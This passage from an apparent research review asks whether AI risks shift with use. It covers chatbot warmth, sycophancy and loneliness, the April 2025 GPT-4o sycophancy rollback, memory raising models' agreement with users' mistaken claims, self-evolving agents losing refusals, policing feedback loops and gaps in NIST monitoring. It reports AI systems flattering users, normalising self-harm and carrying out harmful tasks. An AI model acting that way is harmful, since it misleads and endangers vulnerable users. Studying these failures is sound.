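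After four weeks, the warm and cold versions had the same estimated effect on emotional health, a score that combines depression, anxiety and general well-being (difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Their effects on loneliness and social connection didn't differ significantly either.

Users of the warm versions did become more attached. On 100-point scales, they scored about 6 points higher both on sadness when conversations ended and on wanting AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, the appeal of the warm versions faded, with their lead on how engaging people found them falling from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

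Participants could also choose to say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took a little extra time, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a separate study where people had talked to the AI only once, although the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies. This attachment isn't obviously harmful. It would become harmful if it displaced friends or sleep, but participants showed no measurable loss of social connection over the four weeks.

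*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 US adults were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

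The users didn't spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so another team should replicate the satisfaction result before regulators rely on it. They also chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship. The study compared two chatbots, so it shows the effect of flattery but not whether the users would have been better off without AI.

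In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. This supports the argument behind California's laws, that a provider can lose users by reducing flattery.

None of these effects required memory. The chatbots in the sycophancy trial started afresh each time, and Kirk and colleagues found that giving the model access to past chats mostly made no difference. *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), tested memory directly. In the study, 992 people talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and neither for the third. People felt closer to the AI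 each day, at about the same rate in all three groups.

Memory may still have some effects. In exploratory analyses, people in the memory group increased their disclosure of personal details faster, and in a final task they accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions than people whose AI knew nothing about them. People became less comfortable asking others for advice in both the memory group and the group without personalisation, but not in the questionnaire group, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Without a group that used no AI, Akbulut and colleagues couldn't establish how much of this change came from AI. Five days is also far too short to test an assistant with a year of notes, like the office manager's.

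### Why heavy users are often lonelier

Surveys and usage records generally suggest more harm from AI than trials do. Ibrahim and colleagues cite recent surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but note that the direction of the link is unclear.

Guingrich and Graziano describe a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Researchers assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke. These conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer had consistently worse outcomes. But the researchers did not assign this extra time, so these people may have differed from the others from the start.

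A made-up example shows how large such a difference can be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely before they ever use a chatbot, and 60% of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with 20% of the others. Then 120 of the 280 heavy users (43%) are lonely, compared with 80 of the 720 light users (11%), even though the chatbot has had no effect on anyone. If the chatbot instead ended loneliness for a quarter of the lonely heavy users, 32% of heavy users would still be lonely, and a survey would find nearly three times as much loneliness among heavy users as among light users.

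*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports on more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries who were followed for 12 months, much longer than in any of the loneliness trials above. According to the newsletter selfctrl, people who used chatbots more for company at one point tended to be more emotionally isolated four months later. This order makes it somewhat less likely that loneliness simply caused the use, but a third factor could still explain both. For example, someone who separates from her partner in February may start talking to a chatbot in March and feel most isolated in July, when her friends check on her less often.

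### Harm that an average can hide

Some users can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is near zero. If 5% of users became lonelier by a full standard deviation and the other 95% became less lonely by 0.053 standard deviations, the average change would be zero. If the other 95% didn't change, the average would be an increase of 0.05 standard deviations, which is at the edge of the confidence interval that Kirk and colleagues report for emotional health. Their result rules out a large effect on most people, but it doesn't rule out a serious effect on one person in twenty.

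Researchers can look for a minority harmed by AI use by counting how many people get much worse in each group of a trial. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 British adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 6% to 8% of people had crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety or had clearly worse symptoms, and the rates were very similar in the two groups. Without the hobbies group, readers could easily have blamed the advice for all of these cases. However, both groups used a chatbot, and only once, so the result doesn't show whether months of use would harm a minority.

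Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the AI less but became sadder to leave it, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person would develop this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. That figure is worrying if it holds up, but the pattern describes the direction of two trends and is not a diagnosis. The evidence is also borderline, because the reported p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.05.

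Claims about vulnerable subgroups are unreliable for a similar reason. If researchers test 20 independent subgroups for an effect that doesn't exist, using the usual 5% threshold, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. Subgroups are also small. Guingrich and Graziano found that 31 vulnerable Replika users reported no greater impact on their social lives than 47 others, but a comparison this small would often miss a difference of half a standard deviation.

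The researchers did find that people who attributed more human qualities to Replika reported a larger impact on their relationships, which they consider a possible cause for concern. But those people tended to call the impact helpful, and there was no such link on a separate scale of social health. The correlation with reported impact also appeared, more weakly, among word-game players, so some participants may simply give high ratings to everything.

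Ibrahim and colleagues used a much larger sample and specified in advance which traits they would examine. They found that sycophancy did not have larger effects on people with weak social networks, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This counts against the common assumption that only isolated people are at risk. The finding may not hold for the heaviest users, who are rare in samples of the general public. Only 4% of Kirk and colleagues' participants, for example, used AI for company or emotional support every day before the trial began.

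### Skill and reliance

The best-known field evidence on skill comes from a study of experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies and had worked with AI for three months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the share of their procedures without AI in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth.

*Brainrot* (2026) overstates this evidence by presenting it as proof that exposure to AI damaged the doctors' abilities. The study included only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not significantly decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) explains that a before-and-after comparison can document a decline but can't separate lost skill from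 changes in effort or patients, or from wider trends. Hospitals could separate these causes by introducing the software at randomly chosen times and testing doctors without it.

Experiments on learning give firmer evidence, although many measure performance soon after the help ends. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better during maths practice, but when they later worked alone, they did worse than students who had practised without AI. An AI tutor designed to guide students largely prevented this loss. In randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues, people given brief AI help with maths or reading did worse immediately afterwards and gave up sooner. In Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 programmers, those given AI help with an unfamiliar software library learned less about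 it.

The same review also describes work by Karny and colleagues in which AI help improved performance with no detectable loss of skill afterwards. In a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants, those with AI did better on unfamiliar data science tasks than those without it. But that result concerns what people can do with AI, and a person can get better at producing an analysis with AI without getting better at data science.

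How people use AI help seems to matter more than whether they have it. In an experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with AI available for part of the time. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, which could partly be because weaker solvers ask more often. The researchers' model linked skill more closely to how much independent reasoning people kept doing than to how often they asked for help. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), earlier work showed that assistants that hold back answers can prevent skill loss, but not that their users end up more skilled than people who never had AI.

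It is easier to show that people rely on AI advice than that doing so harms them. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about 76% of people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, compared with 60% of those who discussed hobbies. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Following advice this often is over-reliance, and dangerous, only if the advice is wrong, and the researchers filtered out harmful replies, which made up only 0.09% of the total. Well-being did not differ between the groups after two to three weeks.

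### What the evidence means for each approach

| Possible harm | Evidence for it | Whom and how long | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and lower life satisfaction | One large trial; smaller trials found no significant change | French adults, four weeks | Whether it grows, levels off or fades after a month |
| Less satisfaction with other people | One exploratory result for sycophantic AI | US adults, three weeks | Whether people eventually withdraw from others |
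| Attachment to the AI | One trial of warm and cold versions | British adults, four weeks | Whether it displaces relationships over months |
| Weaker learning | Several randomised experiments | Students and programmers, often soon after one task | How much practice without AI prevents it |
| Loss of an existing skill | One disputed before-and-after study | 19 doctors, about three months | How much of the decline is really lost skill |

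The small average effects support the case for working within the existing frameworks. This evidence would make it hard to justify a long user study for every office assistant. But a provider that monitored well-being by comparing heavy users with light ones would probably find a difference even if its product were harmless. The provider would learn much more by randomly choosing when each new customer gets the memory feature.

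The trials give more support to the proposal to judge whole histories of use. A company that tested warm and cold models only on the first day would have overestimated the warm model's long-term lead in engagement almost threefold and missed users' growing sadness at parting. The trials give less support to the idea that memory is the main source of danger, at least over a few weeks. Luettgau and colleagues found slightly better well-being at follow-up among people whose adviser had personal information about them than among those whose adviser had none.

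The trials suggest limiting two properties in a predetermined change plan, sycophancy and warmth. Warmth would need careful handling because its effects don't rise steadily. On Kirk and colleagues' scale, which runs from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), attachment peaked at about 0.5 and was lower at 1. A plan that allowed any reduction in warmth would let a provider move from 1 to 0.5 and make users more attached. Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at 0.28, so making such a model moderately warmer would move it towards the peak.

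A monitor that re-estimates risk during use could easily be based on the wrong signals. Long hours of use are a poor sign of harm, since lonely people may use a chatbot more even when it helps them. Good ratings can also mislead, because the French participants enjoyed the conversations while their loneliness rose. Both problems are reasons to check a monitor against surveys of users' lives outside the chat.

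The laws on companion chatbots don't match the evidence well. People in the French trial had to hold only one personal conversation a day, and sessions in the trials by Kirk, Akbulut and their colleagues lasted between five and 20 minutes. If those effects are real, they can arise well within the laws' time limits. Turning memory off would not have prevented the effect of sycophancy either. A rule against sycophancy has better support, but the final wording of Adam's Law would not cover much of what the chatbot did in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which was to affirm users' views and reasoning. These trials of loneliness and attachment also recruited adults, while that law protects children. Children may well be more susceptible, but legislators are acting there on reasonable precaution rather than trial evidence.

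## Do AI systems become less safe as they are used?

The trials in the previous section measured changes in people, but a risk assessment also depends on whether the system stays the same. A test before release remains valid for as long as the provider offers that version, unless the system's behaviour drifts with use, in which case the result goes out of date, possibly without anyone noticing.

### Long conversations

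OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The model may, for example, refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but much later in the conversation give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The model's weights don't change during the conversation, so the decline must come from the growing text the model responds to. OpenAI gave no failure rate and didn't say how long a conversation has to be before the problem appears.

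Nine months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. Stored information can make a system safer as well as less safe. For example, OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

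Outside researchers can't read most people's long conversations with AI systems, so some simulate the users. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models played users aged 3 to 29 who talked to an AI companion for 30 simulated days, with up to seven exchanges a day. The simulation gave each user numerical traits, such as separation anxiety on a scale from 0 to 1, and adjusted them after each day's conversation. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the companion's behaviour each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). Six models each played the companion in 72 trials.

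Shen and colleagues tracked how many trials kept an average score at or above the score for their first day.

| Model | Trials still at or above their first-day score by day 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 51.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate long-term safety, and that simulations need to run for about 20 days to capture delayed risks. But their measure, the share of trials that have never dropped below their first-day score, would fall even if a companion never changed. Suppose a companion scores 4 on a random 60% of days and 2 on the rest. A trial that starts with a 4 drops below that score on its first bad day, while a trial that starts with a 2 can never drop lower. The share would be 76% on day 2 and about 41% by day 10, then stay at about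 40%. Chance alone would therefore produce a steep fall followed by a plateau.

The measure can be misleading. GPT-5 has the second-lowest figure in the table but the highest average safety score of the six models. Comparing average scores on the first and last days would be a better test for decline. The simulation is more useful as evidence of the companions' general weaknesses. They scored worst on supporting the independence of users aged 19 to 29 (1.92 out of 4) and on helping them connect with other people (2.06).

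Even a real fall in the scores could have happened because the companion became less safe, or because the simulated user became more vulnerable and started asking harder questions. Researchers could tell which by giving the messages from day 30 to a copy of the companion that has no record of the first 29 days. If that copy replies more safely, the history made the original's replies less safe.

Simulations like this one can show how a system replies given a particular history, but not how those replies affect people. A rise in a simulated child's separation anxiety from 0.4 to 0.9 comes from the program's rules and another model's judgment, and a real child might react quite differently. Simulations also cannot show how many real users would have such a history.

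*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika, a companion app in public use, with nine simulated users who had conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. A clinical psychologist helped select the user descriptions. Each simulated user first had 40 ordinary exchanges with Replika, then went through several risky scenarios of up to 15 turns. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, and in one kind of eating-disorder scenario the rate was 62.5%. Replika often mirrored or normalised dangerous behaviour instead of discouraging it.

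The researchers chose vulnerable users and dangerous subjects, so the 15.2% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary conversations. It also measures how safe Replika was at one stage, not whether it became less safe. Running the same scenarios on accounts with 40 and 4,000 earlier exchanges would show whether it did.

### Memory and user profiles

The evidence on memory is stronger, because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without stored information. Jain and Park used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time without any context. A user profile raised its rate by 45 percentage points, the largest increase, compared with 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for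 GPT 4.1 Mini. The full conversations behind the profiles raised the three models' rates by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. GPT 5.1's rate didn't change significantly with either.

One reason a summary has more effect than the conversation it summarises could be that the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found another reason. They wrote conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morality, and passed them to three commercial memory systems. They then asked a related question and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's mistaken view.

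When GPT-5.2 answered moral questions with the whole conversation available, this happened 5.7% of the time. With the memory systems, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. On science and medical questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Bensal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the step in which the memory system extracts short notes, because this step tends to save the user's claims and discard the assistant's corrections. If the office manager wrote that her sister was unreliable and the assistant replied that one missed call proves very little, such a system might store only what she wrote.

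When users said they accepted the correction, the rate on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user had been right, the memory systems led models to correct their answers to 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had previously got wrong. Memory makes a model more likely to follow the user, whether the user is right or wrong, so its effect on safety depends partly on how often the user is right.

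*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reported a smaller average effect in a larger comparison. The study gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users. It counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

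In the same experiment, a profile of somebody else made little difference. A very long conversation about science, maths and coding lowered the failure rate by 1.5 points, so length alone doesn't make models more agreeable. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question.

In these three experiments, researchers or a separate memory system decided what the model would remember. Many agents now write their own notes, so they choose which of a user's claims to keep. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) tested agents with a simulated user who made a doubtful claim in one chat and asked three neutral questions in a new one. The agent could carry the claim over only by writing it down. Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't.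 In 38.8% of runs, the agent gave the claim more authority in its notes than the user had, for example by recording a passing opinion as a fixed preference.

The gap between 68.1% and 35.6% probably overstates the effect of the notes. An agent may be more likely to save a claim it already finds convincing, and such a claim could influence its later answers even if it weren't saved. Mao and colleagues also tested fixes on one model, which gives better evidence that the notes cause later failures. Editing the stored note reduced those failures from 36.3% to 30.3% in one framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other. It also worked better than correcting the agent in conversation.

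Newer models failed much less often in this test. In one of the frameworks, the failure rate was 71% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for GPT-6-Sol. But a saved note still more than doubled the newer models' failure rate, so testing them with an empty memory would make them look safer than they are for established users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Retraining on users' feedback has already made a widely used product worse. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company had released five major updates to the model in the previous year, each combining many small changes that staff had tested separately. The April update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and OpenAI said each had looked beneficial on its own.

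In the final stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The new signal was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer. But such ratings can also favour agreement, which is why OpenAI believes the signal contributed to the sycophancy.

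The update had done well on standard tests of maths, coding, chat quality and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users in the small trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

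The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on users' ratings. Good ratings in the trial could show that the training had taught the model to please users, but not that the model was safe.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

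OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release even when other results look good, to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and to let volunteers try some versions early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, because it had not announced this one. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback.

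The sycophancy was present on the day of release, so a test that week could have caught it. This makes the episode evidence of drift from one version to the next, not of a single version getting worse with use. The cause is less certain than the outcome, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found that human feedback favours agreement less than people often assume. They examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. In the dataset with the strongest preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. Thumbs-up ratings may be more biased than these comparisons,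 since the user sees only one answer and cannot choose a franker one.

The effect of a slight bias in the reward can still grow during training. The same researchers trained a small Llama model with an automated judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness or social harmony, and compared the result with training that rewarded the opposite of each value. After 10 training steps, the models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often, and after 1,000 steps the gap was 3 points. The researchers chose the 20 values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial models.

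### Agents that learn from their own work

Some agents, which researchers call self-evolving agents, improve by recording lessons from completed tasks and consulting them later. Their weights usually stay fixed, but they may rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools, so an agent can differ considerably from the version its provider tested.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent collect strategies from ordinary programming problems over three rounds. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In other tests, agents learned to repeat whatever had earned good ratings before. For example, a customer service agent whose past refunds had pleased customers might offer a refund to someone who hadn't asked for one. The researchers wrote the agents' histories for these tests, so the results show that the failure is possible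 but not how often it would develop naturally.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents became less safe after gaining experience only from harmless tasks. This happened with all seven models tested. In a test of web browsing, for instance, the share of harmful tasks carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues argue, plausibly, that notes from successful work push the agent towards acting because they describe how to complete a task and almost never when to decline one.

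They also checked whether the extra text had merely distracted the models. When they replaced the notes with equally long instructions, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful tasks and Claude 17%, almost the same as at the start, so the content of the notes was responsible. Adding notes about past refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and health records. It gave the same tasks to an agent that could update itself and to one that couldn't. The self-updating agents failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the fixed agents failed none. But the researchers had searched for cases in which only the self-updating agent failed, so finding them guaranteed a large gap.

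The results for every task tried during the search are a better guide. The self-updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the fixed agents failed 833 (24%). Only the self-updating agent failed in 514 pairs of attempts, and only the fixed agent failed in 242, so updating sometimes prevented a failure. Even these rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the search kept revising tasks to provoke failures.

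Self-updating also made the agents more useful, which gives companies a reason to offer the feature despite the risk. In the selected cases, self-updating agents completed 47% of the final tasks, compared with 36% for the fixed agents. Failures were most common when agents could write their own tools. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked, though it should have done so by default. That mistake would affect every later task that used the tool.

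These experiments used test environments and research versions of agents. They are a strong reason to retest an agent after it has worked for a while, but they don't show how many agents in people's homes and offices have become less safe.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

Feedback loops can also make a system's results worse over time. The classic example is predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) recounts how Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed in 2016 that forecasting drug crime from arrest data could send more and more police to Black communities. They used data from Oakland, California, according to *FairSense* (2025).

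Ensign and colleagues later reduced the problem to one police officer and two neighbourhoods. Each day, their model sends the officer to a neighbourhood picked at random, with better odds for the one that has more recorded crime. If the officer discovers a crime there, it goes into the record and raises that neighbourhood's odds of being picked the next day. Crimes in the other neighbourhood go undiscovered.

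The loop is easy to calculate if the software follows a simpler rule and sends the only patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime. Suppose North and South have the same amount of crime, but by chance the record shows 11 crimes in North and 10 in South. If the patrol discovers one crime every two days, after 100 days the record will show 61 crimes in North and still 10 in South. North will then appear to have about six times as much crime as South, and the forecasts will look accurate because the police keep finding crime where the software sends them.

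Reports from residents weaken the loop. If residents of each neighbourhood also reported 50 crimes in those 100 days, the record would contain 111 crimes in North and 60 in South, a ratio of less than two to one, but the patrol would still go to North every day.

The commercial system PredPol had a similar problem. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) summarises research showing that once crime is unevenly distributed, PredPol makes the hot spots hotter and the cold spots colder. According to a comparison the primer cites, this kind of model works well for earthquakes because seismographs record them wherever they happen, whereas police patrols discover crime only where they go.

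Ensign and colleagues proposed adjusting the data for how likely the software was to send a patrol to each neighbourhood. Suppose the patrol spends 90 days in North and 10 in South, and discovers 45 crimes in North and 5 in South. Dividing the first figure by 0.9 and the second by 0.1 gives 50 for each neighbourhood, which is correct. The method needs at least some patrols in both places. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* questions whether the method applies to systems that also use data police don't collect on patrol, such as weather, public events and the locations of shops selling alcohol.

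More recent work suggests that the loop is less regular than the two-neighbourhood model implies. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems with real crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios but could subside for a while when changes in reported crime drew the police to other neighbourhoods. An assessor who checked during such a period might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

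Police forces have used this kind of software widely, but these findings come from models and simulations. A police force could measure the feedback loop directly by sending some patrols to randomly chosen areas and comparing what they find with the forecasts. The same approach would work for the lender's tool and other systems with the feedback loops that Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act is meant to limit.

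### Which changes have reached deployed systems

| How the system changes | Evidence from deployed systems | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | OpenAI reported weaker safeguards in ChatGPT, without a rate | The 30-day simulation can't separate decline from chance |
| Memory and profiles | OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect | Strong, with large differences between models |
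| Retraining on feedback | The GPT-4o update, with a cause that OpenAI considers likely | A small effect in one small model |
| Agents' own experience | Not measured in these studies | Safety fell on all seven models in one study |
| Loops through outside data | Wide use by police, but no direct measurement of the loop | Simulations, some with real crime data |

Both cases in deployed systems involve ChatGPT, and the public knows about them because OpenAI chose to describe them. Other companies may have had similar problems without disclosing them, so we can't infer much from these two cases about how common such declines are.

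The experiments show that decline isn't inevitable. In Jain and Park's study, a sycophancy test with an empty memory would have predicted how GPT 5.1 treated users reasonably well, but how Gemini 2.5 Pro did very poorly. An assessor can't know in advance whether such a test will work for a provider's model, and a provider that replaces its model twice a year may switch from one that the test works for to one that it doesn't, or the reverse.

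## Can slow harms be measured in time, and at what cost to privacy?

Harm to an AI system's users takes longer to appear than a change in the system's replies and is much harder to count. Every view on changing risk, except the case for fixed legal duties, depends on someone noticing a change before it hurts many people.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 0.10% of an assistant's users develop a serious problem over six months, such as giving up a treatment they need, and that a new memory feature would raise this to 0.15%. To find out, the provider gives the feature to one randomly chosen group and withholds it from another. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. If the two rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

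$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people, where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. For this example, $n$ is about 78,000. The study would expect 78 people with the problem in one group and 117 in the other.

| Rate without the feature | Rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
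| 0.10% | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.6 million |

The French trial on loneliness, the largest of the chatbot trials, had about 6,200 people in each group. With groups of that size, the expected number of cases would be six in one group and nine in the other, and the chance of detecting the difference would be little more than one in ten. The French trial could detect small changes in loneliness because everyone has a loneliness score, whereas people who don't develop a rare problem add very little information.

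Users can also be harmed while the provider waits for the result. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If a provider released the feature to that many people at once, the rise would harm an extra 450,000 of them in the six months before the provider found out. If only the 78,000 people in the study had the feature, it would harm about 39. Releasing the feature slowly would prevent far more harm than analysing the data faster, but the provider would have to hold back something that people may want.

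### What usage data can add

A large provider already has enough users for such a study. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, those rates would mean about 630,000 and 1.35 million people. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this because, as OpenAI notes, distress exists in every society, so some will appear in the conversations of any product with this many users.

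Usage data are better suited to finding a trend than a cause, but even a trend can be misleading when the signs are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of users with signs of psychosis and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 of whom have such signs, it would flag about 5,630 people. If the number with signs rose by half, it would flag about 310 more. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 0.55%, perhaps because people had started using new slang, it would flag about 500 more, even though the number with signs had not changed.

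OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones because its definitions and methods will change. A provider can reduce this problem by running the old and new detectors on the same week's conversations and having clinicians check a random sample of the conversations they flag.

Even with millions of users, comparisons of heavy and light users are biased, since people who turn memory on may have had more troubles to begin with. Choosing at random who gets memory first would avoid that bias, but the provider would still need to measure the outcome outside the conversations. Memory seemed to speed up personal disclosure in the Google DeepMind study, so a detector could find more signs of distress in the memory group just because those users wrote more about themselves. Li and colleagues add that even a complete conversation history leaves out the user's other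 sources of advice and the events in her life, so it can't replace a study of the user.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST has looked at why monitoring is so difficult in practice. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report numbered NIST AI 800-4, describe three online workshops that the agency held in April and May 2025. The sessions had 33, 26 and 157 participants, which makes 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring:

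| Category | What an organisation monitors |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether its infrastructure gives consistent service |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and other rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it has wide effects on human flourishing |

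Slow harms to users belong mostly under human factors. This category made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and it covered a wider range of problems than the other categories. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it. Participants wanted to know more about feedback loops between people and AI, who uses a system (for example, children or doctors), and how users' behaviour changes as they use it.

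They also doubted that providers could learn much by asking users. One participant said that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy people would answer them. This is a problem for the proposal to check a risk monitor against monthly questions about users' friendships. A provider would probably have to pay a fixed group of people to keep answering. Another participant complained that internal approval for a study can take months, even when the study is exempt from the rules on human subjects.

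Incident reports don't fill the gap. Rao and colleagues cite a paper's question about how such reports could capture a harm spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". They also list how to monitor over time, instead of incident by incident, as an open question. Their report collects expert opinion, so it can't show how many companies monitor for slow harms or how well. But it is fairly good evidence that regulators have no accepted method to require.

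### Assessors who score the same risk differently

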